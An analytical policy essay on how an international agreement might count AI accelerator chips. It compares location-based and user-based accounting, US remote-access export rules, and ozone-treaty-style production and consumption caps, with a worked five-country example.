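Until recently, US export rules treated renting a chip differently from buying one. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, advised that supplying computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But in guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences to export advanced chips meant for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

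The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, brings the rules on renting chips closer to those on buying them. It restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a country to overseas data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The stated aim is to keep these companies from training advanced AI models on American chips. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

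According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides these companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, or exactly 200 B300s, which would not fill three racks. Data centres linked into a single system count together. The requirement depends on a company's ultimate parent, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris but not a French company's office in Shanghai.

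The rule also covers later changes in use. A Malaysian data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it can rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold, even though the chips don't move. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

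The rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever will use them, unless they are for a company with an American headquarters or parent and the supplier reports the transaction. The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia said that data centres must comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

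The US rule is a licensing requirement and doesn't add the rented chips to China's total. A Chinese company could also stay below the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP per data centre by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000 chips. An account that assigned chips to their users would have to add up such rentals across data centres and countries.

### Counting by location or by user

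Suppose a host country imports 10,000 accelerators, each with a weight of 1, and its data centres rent 60 percent of them to companies in another country. Neither country makes or exports any. The consumption figures depend on which counting rule each country follows.

| Host's rule | Customers' country's rule | Host's consumption | Customers' country's consumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
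| Location | Location | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| User | User | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Location | User | 10,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| User | Location | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

The total is right when both countries use the same rule. If the host counts everything on its territory while the other country counts what its companies rent, both count the same 6,000 chips. In the bottom row, neither country counts those 6,000 because each leaves them to the other.

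Double counting can also occur when every country counts by user. Suppose the customer is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out all 6,000 chips to a company in China. If Singapore adds the chips when its company rents them but doesn't subtract them when the company rents them out again, they count toward both countries' consumption, and the total is again 16,000. This is the same mistake as counting re-exported chips when they arrive but not when they leave, except that customs officers see neither rental.

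Countries would also have to agree on who the user is. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia to run an app for customers in Indonesia. Under the US rule, the user would be treated as Chinese because its parent company is, which makes sense if the concern is who directs the work. A country that counted by the address on the contract would assign the same chips to Singapore.

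Rentals fit awkwardly into a formula that counts each chip once. If foreign customers rent 6,000 of a host country's 10,000 chips and leave after a year, those 6,000 return to the host's account, and the host could exceed its limit without importing anything. An alternative is to count chip-years. If the customers rent the 6,000 chips for six months, they use 3,000 of that year's 10,000 chip-years, and the other 7,000 count toward the host, including any time the chips stand idle. This would measure use more fairly, but it would be a different account that needs its own limits and has to cover every chip already installed.

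### Which count is fairer

Counting chips by user reflects who gets the computing better than counting them by location. If chips were counted by location and Malaysia, with a limit of 10,000, rented 6,000 to foreign customers, Malaysian universities and companies would have to share the other 4,000, while the customers' country could still import chips up to its own limit. A country with a tight limit could therefore get around it by renting chips in countries with looser limits.

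The host country collects taxes and electricity payments, and its government can inspect the data centre, cut off its power or seize the machines. In a crisis, the foreign customers might lose access to all 6,000 chips while the host kept them. Location is therefore the better measure of which country could take control of the computing power.

The world total is the same whether chips are counted where they are located or where their users are, as long as every country applies the same rule. An agreement concerned only with that total could therefore count by location without much unfairness. If the agreement was meant to limit what particular countries can do with AI, counting chips only against the host country would miss much of the relevant computing, because users in other countries can access the chips remotely.

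### Which count inspectors can check

A chip's location is far easier to verify than the nationality of its users. Inspectors can compare customs records with serial numbers and visit a data centre to see whether its 10,000 accelerators are there. To establish that foreign companies use 6,000 of them, inspectors need contracts, bills and usage records, and the data centre operator or its customers keep most of these. A shell company can hide the real customer. One chip can also serve customers in a dozen countries within a minute, so dividing use by nationality is close to meaningless for small users.

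Current US rules show what governments might ask for. Under the January 2026 rule on exports to China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list remote end users located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule requires data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership. These checks should catch careless customers, though a customer determined to evade them could still lie about who owns it.

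It would be most practical to count every chip toward the consumption of the country hosting it, and to require that country to report large rentals to foreign customers in a separate table. That table would not affect any country's consumption, so a mistake in it couldn't cause double counting. The reporting threshold could be the American 12 million TPP, applied to each customer's total across all data centres in the country. If one customer had ten rentals of 700 H100s each, they would then be reported as a single rental of 7,000. If the customer's country reported the same rentals, inspectors could compare the two lists.

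### Transferring allowances to the host

Governments could deal with the unfairness to the host by transferring allowances between countries. The ozone treaty allows such transfers for production and for HCFC consumption, and Appendix II lists them among the things parties must report as they occur.

Suppose the host has a limit of 5,000 and the customers' country has a limit of 20,000. The host can't import 10,000 chips. If the customers' country transfers 6,000 units to the host, the host's limit rises to 11,000 and the customers' country's limit falls to 14,000. The host can now import the chips and has 1,000 units to spare. The combined limit is still 25,000, and each chip counts once, in the country where it is located.

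The customers' country would want protection, since its companies could lose access to the rented chips after it had transferred allowances to the host. It might transfer allowances only for leases of several years, or require the host to return some of them if a lease ended early. Short rentals would still count against the host's allowances, and the host could include their cost in the rent.

None of this would help with customers from a country outside the agreement, because that country would have no allowances to transfer. If China stayed out, every accelerator that Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would use up part of Malaysia's own limit, and Malaysia would have to decide whether the rent was worth that.

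## A full year's account for five countries under different counting rules

Five invented countries trade accelerators for a year. Maker has all the packaging plants, Assembler builds servers, Hub buys and sells loose accelerators, and User has most of the data centres. These four belong to the agreement, while the fifth country, Outsider, does not and makes no chips. Every accelerator has a weight of 1, every shipment arrives in the year it leaves, and every record is correct. Any difference between the results therefore comes from the counting rule.

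Maker packages a million accelerators. It keeps 50,000 and sells 700,000 to Assembler, 200,000 to Hub and 50,000 to Outsider. Assembler keeps 50,000 and sends the other 650,000 to User inside servers. Hub keeps 50,000 and sells 120,000 to User and 30,000 to Outsider. From here on, all figures for the five countries are in thousands.

| Country | Made | Imported | Exported to members | Exported to Outsider | Kept |
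|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Assembler | 0 | 700 | 650 | 0 | 50 |
| Hub | 0 | 200 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| User | 0 | 770 | 0 | 0 | 770 |
| Outsider | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

### The same year under five rules

| Rule | Maker | Assembler | Hub | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone formula, servers counted | 1,000 − 900 = **100** | 700 − 650 = **50** | 200 − 120 = **80** | 650 + 120 = **770** | **1,000** |
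| Same, all exports deducted | 1,000 − 950 = **50** | 700 − 650 = **50** | 200 − 150 = **50** | 650 + 120 = **770** | **920** |
| Literal ozone rule | 1,000 − 900 = **100** | 700 − 0 = **700** | 200 − 120 = **80** | 0 + 120 = **120** | **1,000** |
| Production only | **1,000** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1,000** |
| Gross imports only | **0** | **700** | **200** | 650 + 120 = **770** | **1,670** |

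When servers are counted, the ozone formula's total equals the number of chips made. Maker kept only 50 chips, but its figure is 100 because it can't deduct exports to a non-party. Hub's figure is 30 more than it kept for the same reason. If members could deduct every export, each member's figure would equal what it kept, but the 80 chips in Outsider would not be counted anywhere.

The literal rule doesn't count exports or imports of chips that are already in servers. Assembler can't deduct the 650 it sent to User, and User doesn't add them, so Assembler's figure is 14 times the number of chips it kept.

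The gross import total is too high because it includes 770 chips twice. Members imported 900 chips from Maker, and User then imported 770 of those again. A draft in UNEP's records from April 1987 offered negotiators another option, a limit on production plus imports. By that measure, the four members' total would be 2,670 chips.

### What a 10 percent cut would do

A high figure doesn't by itself hurt a country if limits are a percentage of what each country recorded in a base year, because the country also starts with a high limit. China is in this position under the ozone treaty. It makes more than 80 percent of the world's household air conditioners, according to iGDP's *F-Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2024), a brief from a Chinese think tank. The refrigerant its factories put into exported units counts toward Chinese consumption, but it also counted in China's base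 years. A negotiator would care more about which country has to give something up when the limits fall, and who makes that choice.

Suppose every limit is 10 percent below this year's figure. With servers counted, the ozone formula gives limits of 90, 45, 72 and 693, which add up to 900. User loses 77 chips and can plan for the cut. Maker and Hub would object most, because their sales to Outsider now count against the same limit as their own use. If Hub keeps its 50 chips, its limit of 72 leaves only 22 to sell to Outsider.

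If members can deduct all exports, their limits add up to 828. Maker can still make 1,000 chips and sell the other 172 to Outsider, which gains all 92 chips that the members gave up. User would refuse this rule, but Maker and Hub would probably like it.

The literal rule gives Assembler a limit of 630. If it keeps 50, it can send User 580 chips in servers, and User can import another 108 loose chips, for a total of 688. That is close to the 693 User would get under the first rule, but Assembler's government would decide which foreign customers don't get enough chips. User would also find it hard to build its own servers, because the loose chips would count against its limit of 108.

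Assembler would refuse the literal rule because the rule would cap its export industry. Taiwan would have even more reason to refuse, since it fills Maker's role and much of Assembler's. Data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of Taiwan's $574.3 billion in exports from January to August 2026 (Chatterjee 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). If Maker and Assembler were one country, its figure would be 800 under the literal rule and 150 with servers counted.

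With a limit on production only, Maker makes 900 chips and chooses who loses the other 100. Buyers would refuse this rule, but Maker might accept it because scarcity would raise the price, and an increase of just over 11 percent would bring in as much revenue from 900 chips as from 1,000. Maker would still lose the chance to grow. *AI drives exports to near record high* (Hsu, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports in May 2026 were 51.7 percent higher than a year earlier, an increase its finance ministry attributed to demand for AI and cloud computing.

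A limit on gross imports would not cap Maker's own use or its direct sales to Outsider. It would also apply the cut to some chips twice. Assembler could import 630 chips and send 580 on to User. Hub could import 180 and, after keeping its 50 and selling 30 to Outsider, send 100 on to User. User would therefore receive 680 chips, although its own limit allowed 693. Assembler and Hub would both reject this rule because it limits the chips they handle for other countries as well as the ones they keep.

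### How companies would respond

Companies would try to lower their countries' figures by changing the route, even if the chips ended up in the same places.

With servers counted, the ozone formula gives no reason to move server assembly. If User built its own servers, it would import 770 loose chips and its figure would stay the same. But under the literal rule, moving the assembly of servers containing 650 chips from Assembler to Hub would reduce Assembler's figure to 50 and raise Hub's to 730. Server factories would therefore move to whichever country had the most room under its limit.

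A limit on gross imports would reward a country for packaging chips at home. If User imported dies and memory and packaged 200 accelerators itself, its figure would fall from 770 to 570 with no loss of computing power. It would also give traders a reason to keep goods in transit. If the 120 chips bound for User never cleared customs in Hub, Hub's figure would fall from 200 to 80.

The ozone formula has its own weakness, because it counts chips sold to non-parties against the last member to own them. Maker could sell Outsider's 50 chips through Hub, which would lower Maker's figure to 50 and raise Hub's to 130. The total would still be 1,000, but a small country with a generous limit and few data centres could charge other members a fee to sell through it.

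### The records each rule needs

A production limit needs the fewest records. Inspectors could count output at the packaging plants and check it against stocks and deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists suitable tools, including inventory audits at chip factories and custody records for components.

Inspectors counting chips at packaging would have few places to visit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC controls essentially all capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins dies and memory in most advanced accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of that capacity and of the high-bandwidth memory supply by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Counting at packaging is therefore much easier than at the wafer factories,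 where inspectors would have to separate AI dies from a much larger number of other chips.

The component count still has gaps. Epoch AI could not attribute about 38 percent of the high-bandwidth memory supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the four companies. Chinese firms were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls, which could explain much of this.

Finding out where chips went is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres for only 15 percent. They had looked only for large sites, so a government with customs records and inspectors should do better.

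Calculating gross imports requires a chip count on every import declaration, but no export records. Deducting exports requires a chip count on every export declaration as well. The ozone formula also requires the destination of each export, because sales to Outsider are not deducted. The literal rule requires no chip count for servers, but it produces the least useful figures for the countries that build and buy them.

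### When 200 chips go to Outsider instead

Now suppose User buys 200 fewer chips in servers from Assembler, and Outsider buys those 200 directly from Maker. Production is still 1,000. User ends the year with 570 chips and Outsider with 280.

| Rule | Maker | Assembler | Hub | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone formula, servers counted | 300 (+200) | 50 | 80 | 570 (−200) | 1,000 |
| Same, all exports deducted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 570 (−200) | 720 (−200) |
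| Literal ozone rule | 300 (+200) | 500 (−200) | 80 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Production only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Gross imports only | 0 | 500 (−200) | 200 | 570 (−200) | 1,270 (−400) |

Under two of the rules, the members appear to have reduced their consumption, although the world has as many chips as before. Under the gross import rule, the apparent reduction is 400 chips, because each of the 200 chips previously entered two member countries and was counted both times.

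The first rule moves the 200 from User's figure to Maker's. If the limits were this year's original figures, Maker would be 200 over its limit of 100 and could not legally make the sale, while User would have 200 units to spare. If the agreement let members transfer consumption allowances, User could sell those units to Maker, and the sale to Outsider could go ahead. User would therefore have a veto over Outsider's supply, which User might value more than the money from selling the units.

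The production-only figures don't change. That is the right result if members care only about how many chips exist, but it would be unacceptable to a member that joined because it feared Outsider's computing power.

### Is one cap enough?

If a few plants package nearly all accelerators, capping their output seems to make the rest of the account unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten think the concentrated supply chain makes it feasible to monitor production or, if necessary, halt it. They also think hidden factories can't currently make frontier AI chips. Two of the eight proposals they reviewed include production caps, and none of the policy categories in their review is a limit on each country's consumption.

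There is a good case for a production cap. It counts each chip once, before the chip crosses a border, and doesn't depend on Hub's customs service or on User's willingness to report its own imports. It also covers Outsider's purchases without anyone having to trace them.

Before the 2016 agreement on HFCs, a group representing European producers made the opposite argument, that a consumption cap would make legal control of production unnecessary, according to Cooling Post's *HFC producers call for phase-down agreement*. The group still wanted countries to report production. In the invented account, a consumption cap would in theory limit production, because under the first rule the members' consumption always adds up to Maker's output. If their limits add up to 900, Maker can't make more than 900.

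But this depends on tight limits and complete records. If Hub got a limit of 300 to allow for growth and the others stayed at their original figures, the limits would total 1,220, and Maker could raise its output by 220. If User failed to record 100 arrivals, Maker could make 1,100 chips while the recorded total stayed at 1,000. A production cap of 1,000 would prevent both increases.

The parties to the ozone treaty have kept limits on both production and consumption, even where production is highly concentrated. China's environment ministry, quoted by iGDP, says the country makes more than 80 percent of the world's HFCs. The HFC agreement still limits both, and 173 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified it, according to a draft of UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In 2004, the parties settled a dispute over methyl bromide exemptions by capping both use and production. IISD, which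 reports on environmental negotiations, called this a "double-cap". These precedents are only partly relevant to chips, because a consumption limit on refrigerants pushes importing countries to change their equipment, whereas an accelerator has no harmless substitute.

Accelerator production is also less concentrated than TSMC's position suggests. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese vendors would ship about 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025 and about 13 percent of the world total. If their shipments grew at the same rate in 2027, they would rise by another 2.9 million, even if Taiwan kept strictly to a cap.

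That leak would start small. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, counting the Nvidia chips they had bought, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But a production cap that leaves out China would get weaker each year, and a consumption cap on the other members wouldn't fix that.

If all the large producers joined, a production cap could control the world total by itself. Consumption limits would still matter to buyers because, without them, Maker alone would decide who gets the chips.

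### A guaranteed share for buyers

Buyers might accept a production cap alone if it came with a guaranteed share of the output. Negotiators considered something similar in 1987. A clause in UNEP's April draft, still in brackets, would have let a country that made no CFCs "produce or have produced for it" an amount up to its import limit.

This would not work for chips if the shares were based on gross imports. Assembler could claim 700, Hub 200 and User 770, a total of 1,670 from plants that make 1,000. The shares would have to be based on what each country keeps, which is 50, 50 and 770. To work that out, officials would have to subtract exports from imports and count the chips inside servers, which would require almost all the records that a production cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

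Capping both production and consumption would protect buyers without a separate promise. If production is capped at 900 and the consumption limits also add up to 900, Maker can't give User's 693 chips to anyone else. The chips would put the other members over their limits, and sales to Outsider count against Maker's own limit of 90. Maker could deprive User of chips only by leaving its plants idle. The protection disappears if the consumption limits add up to much more than production, because Maker can then choose among buyers again.

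A treaty could also give buyers some of the production rights. The ozone treaty's baseline for HCFC production does this by averaging a production figure and a consumption figure. Applied to the first row of the account, the same method would give Maker (1,000 + 100) ÷ 2 = 550, Assembler 25, Hub 40 and User 385. To make more than 550 chips, Maker would need its customers' rights, and the customers would need Maker's plants to use those rights. User could offer its rights in return for delivery at an agreed price, which a guaranteed number of chips alone would not secure.

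*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers countries a different reason to join. Members could keep using their AI chips if inspectors could verify that they were using them safely. This would reassure countries that already had plenty of chips, but it would not guarantee more for those with few.

User would gain more from production rights if it could use them outside Maker. The ozone treaty's definition of industrial rationalization, reproduced in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), covers transfers of production between countries in response to expected shortages after plant closures. If an earthquake or a blockade closed Maker's plants, a similar rule would let another country with the necessary plants take over its quota. In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for its Arizona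 factories, according to Digital Journal's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs* (2026). Those factories would help only if Arizona could also package the chips.
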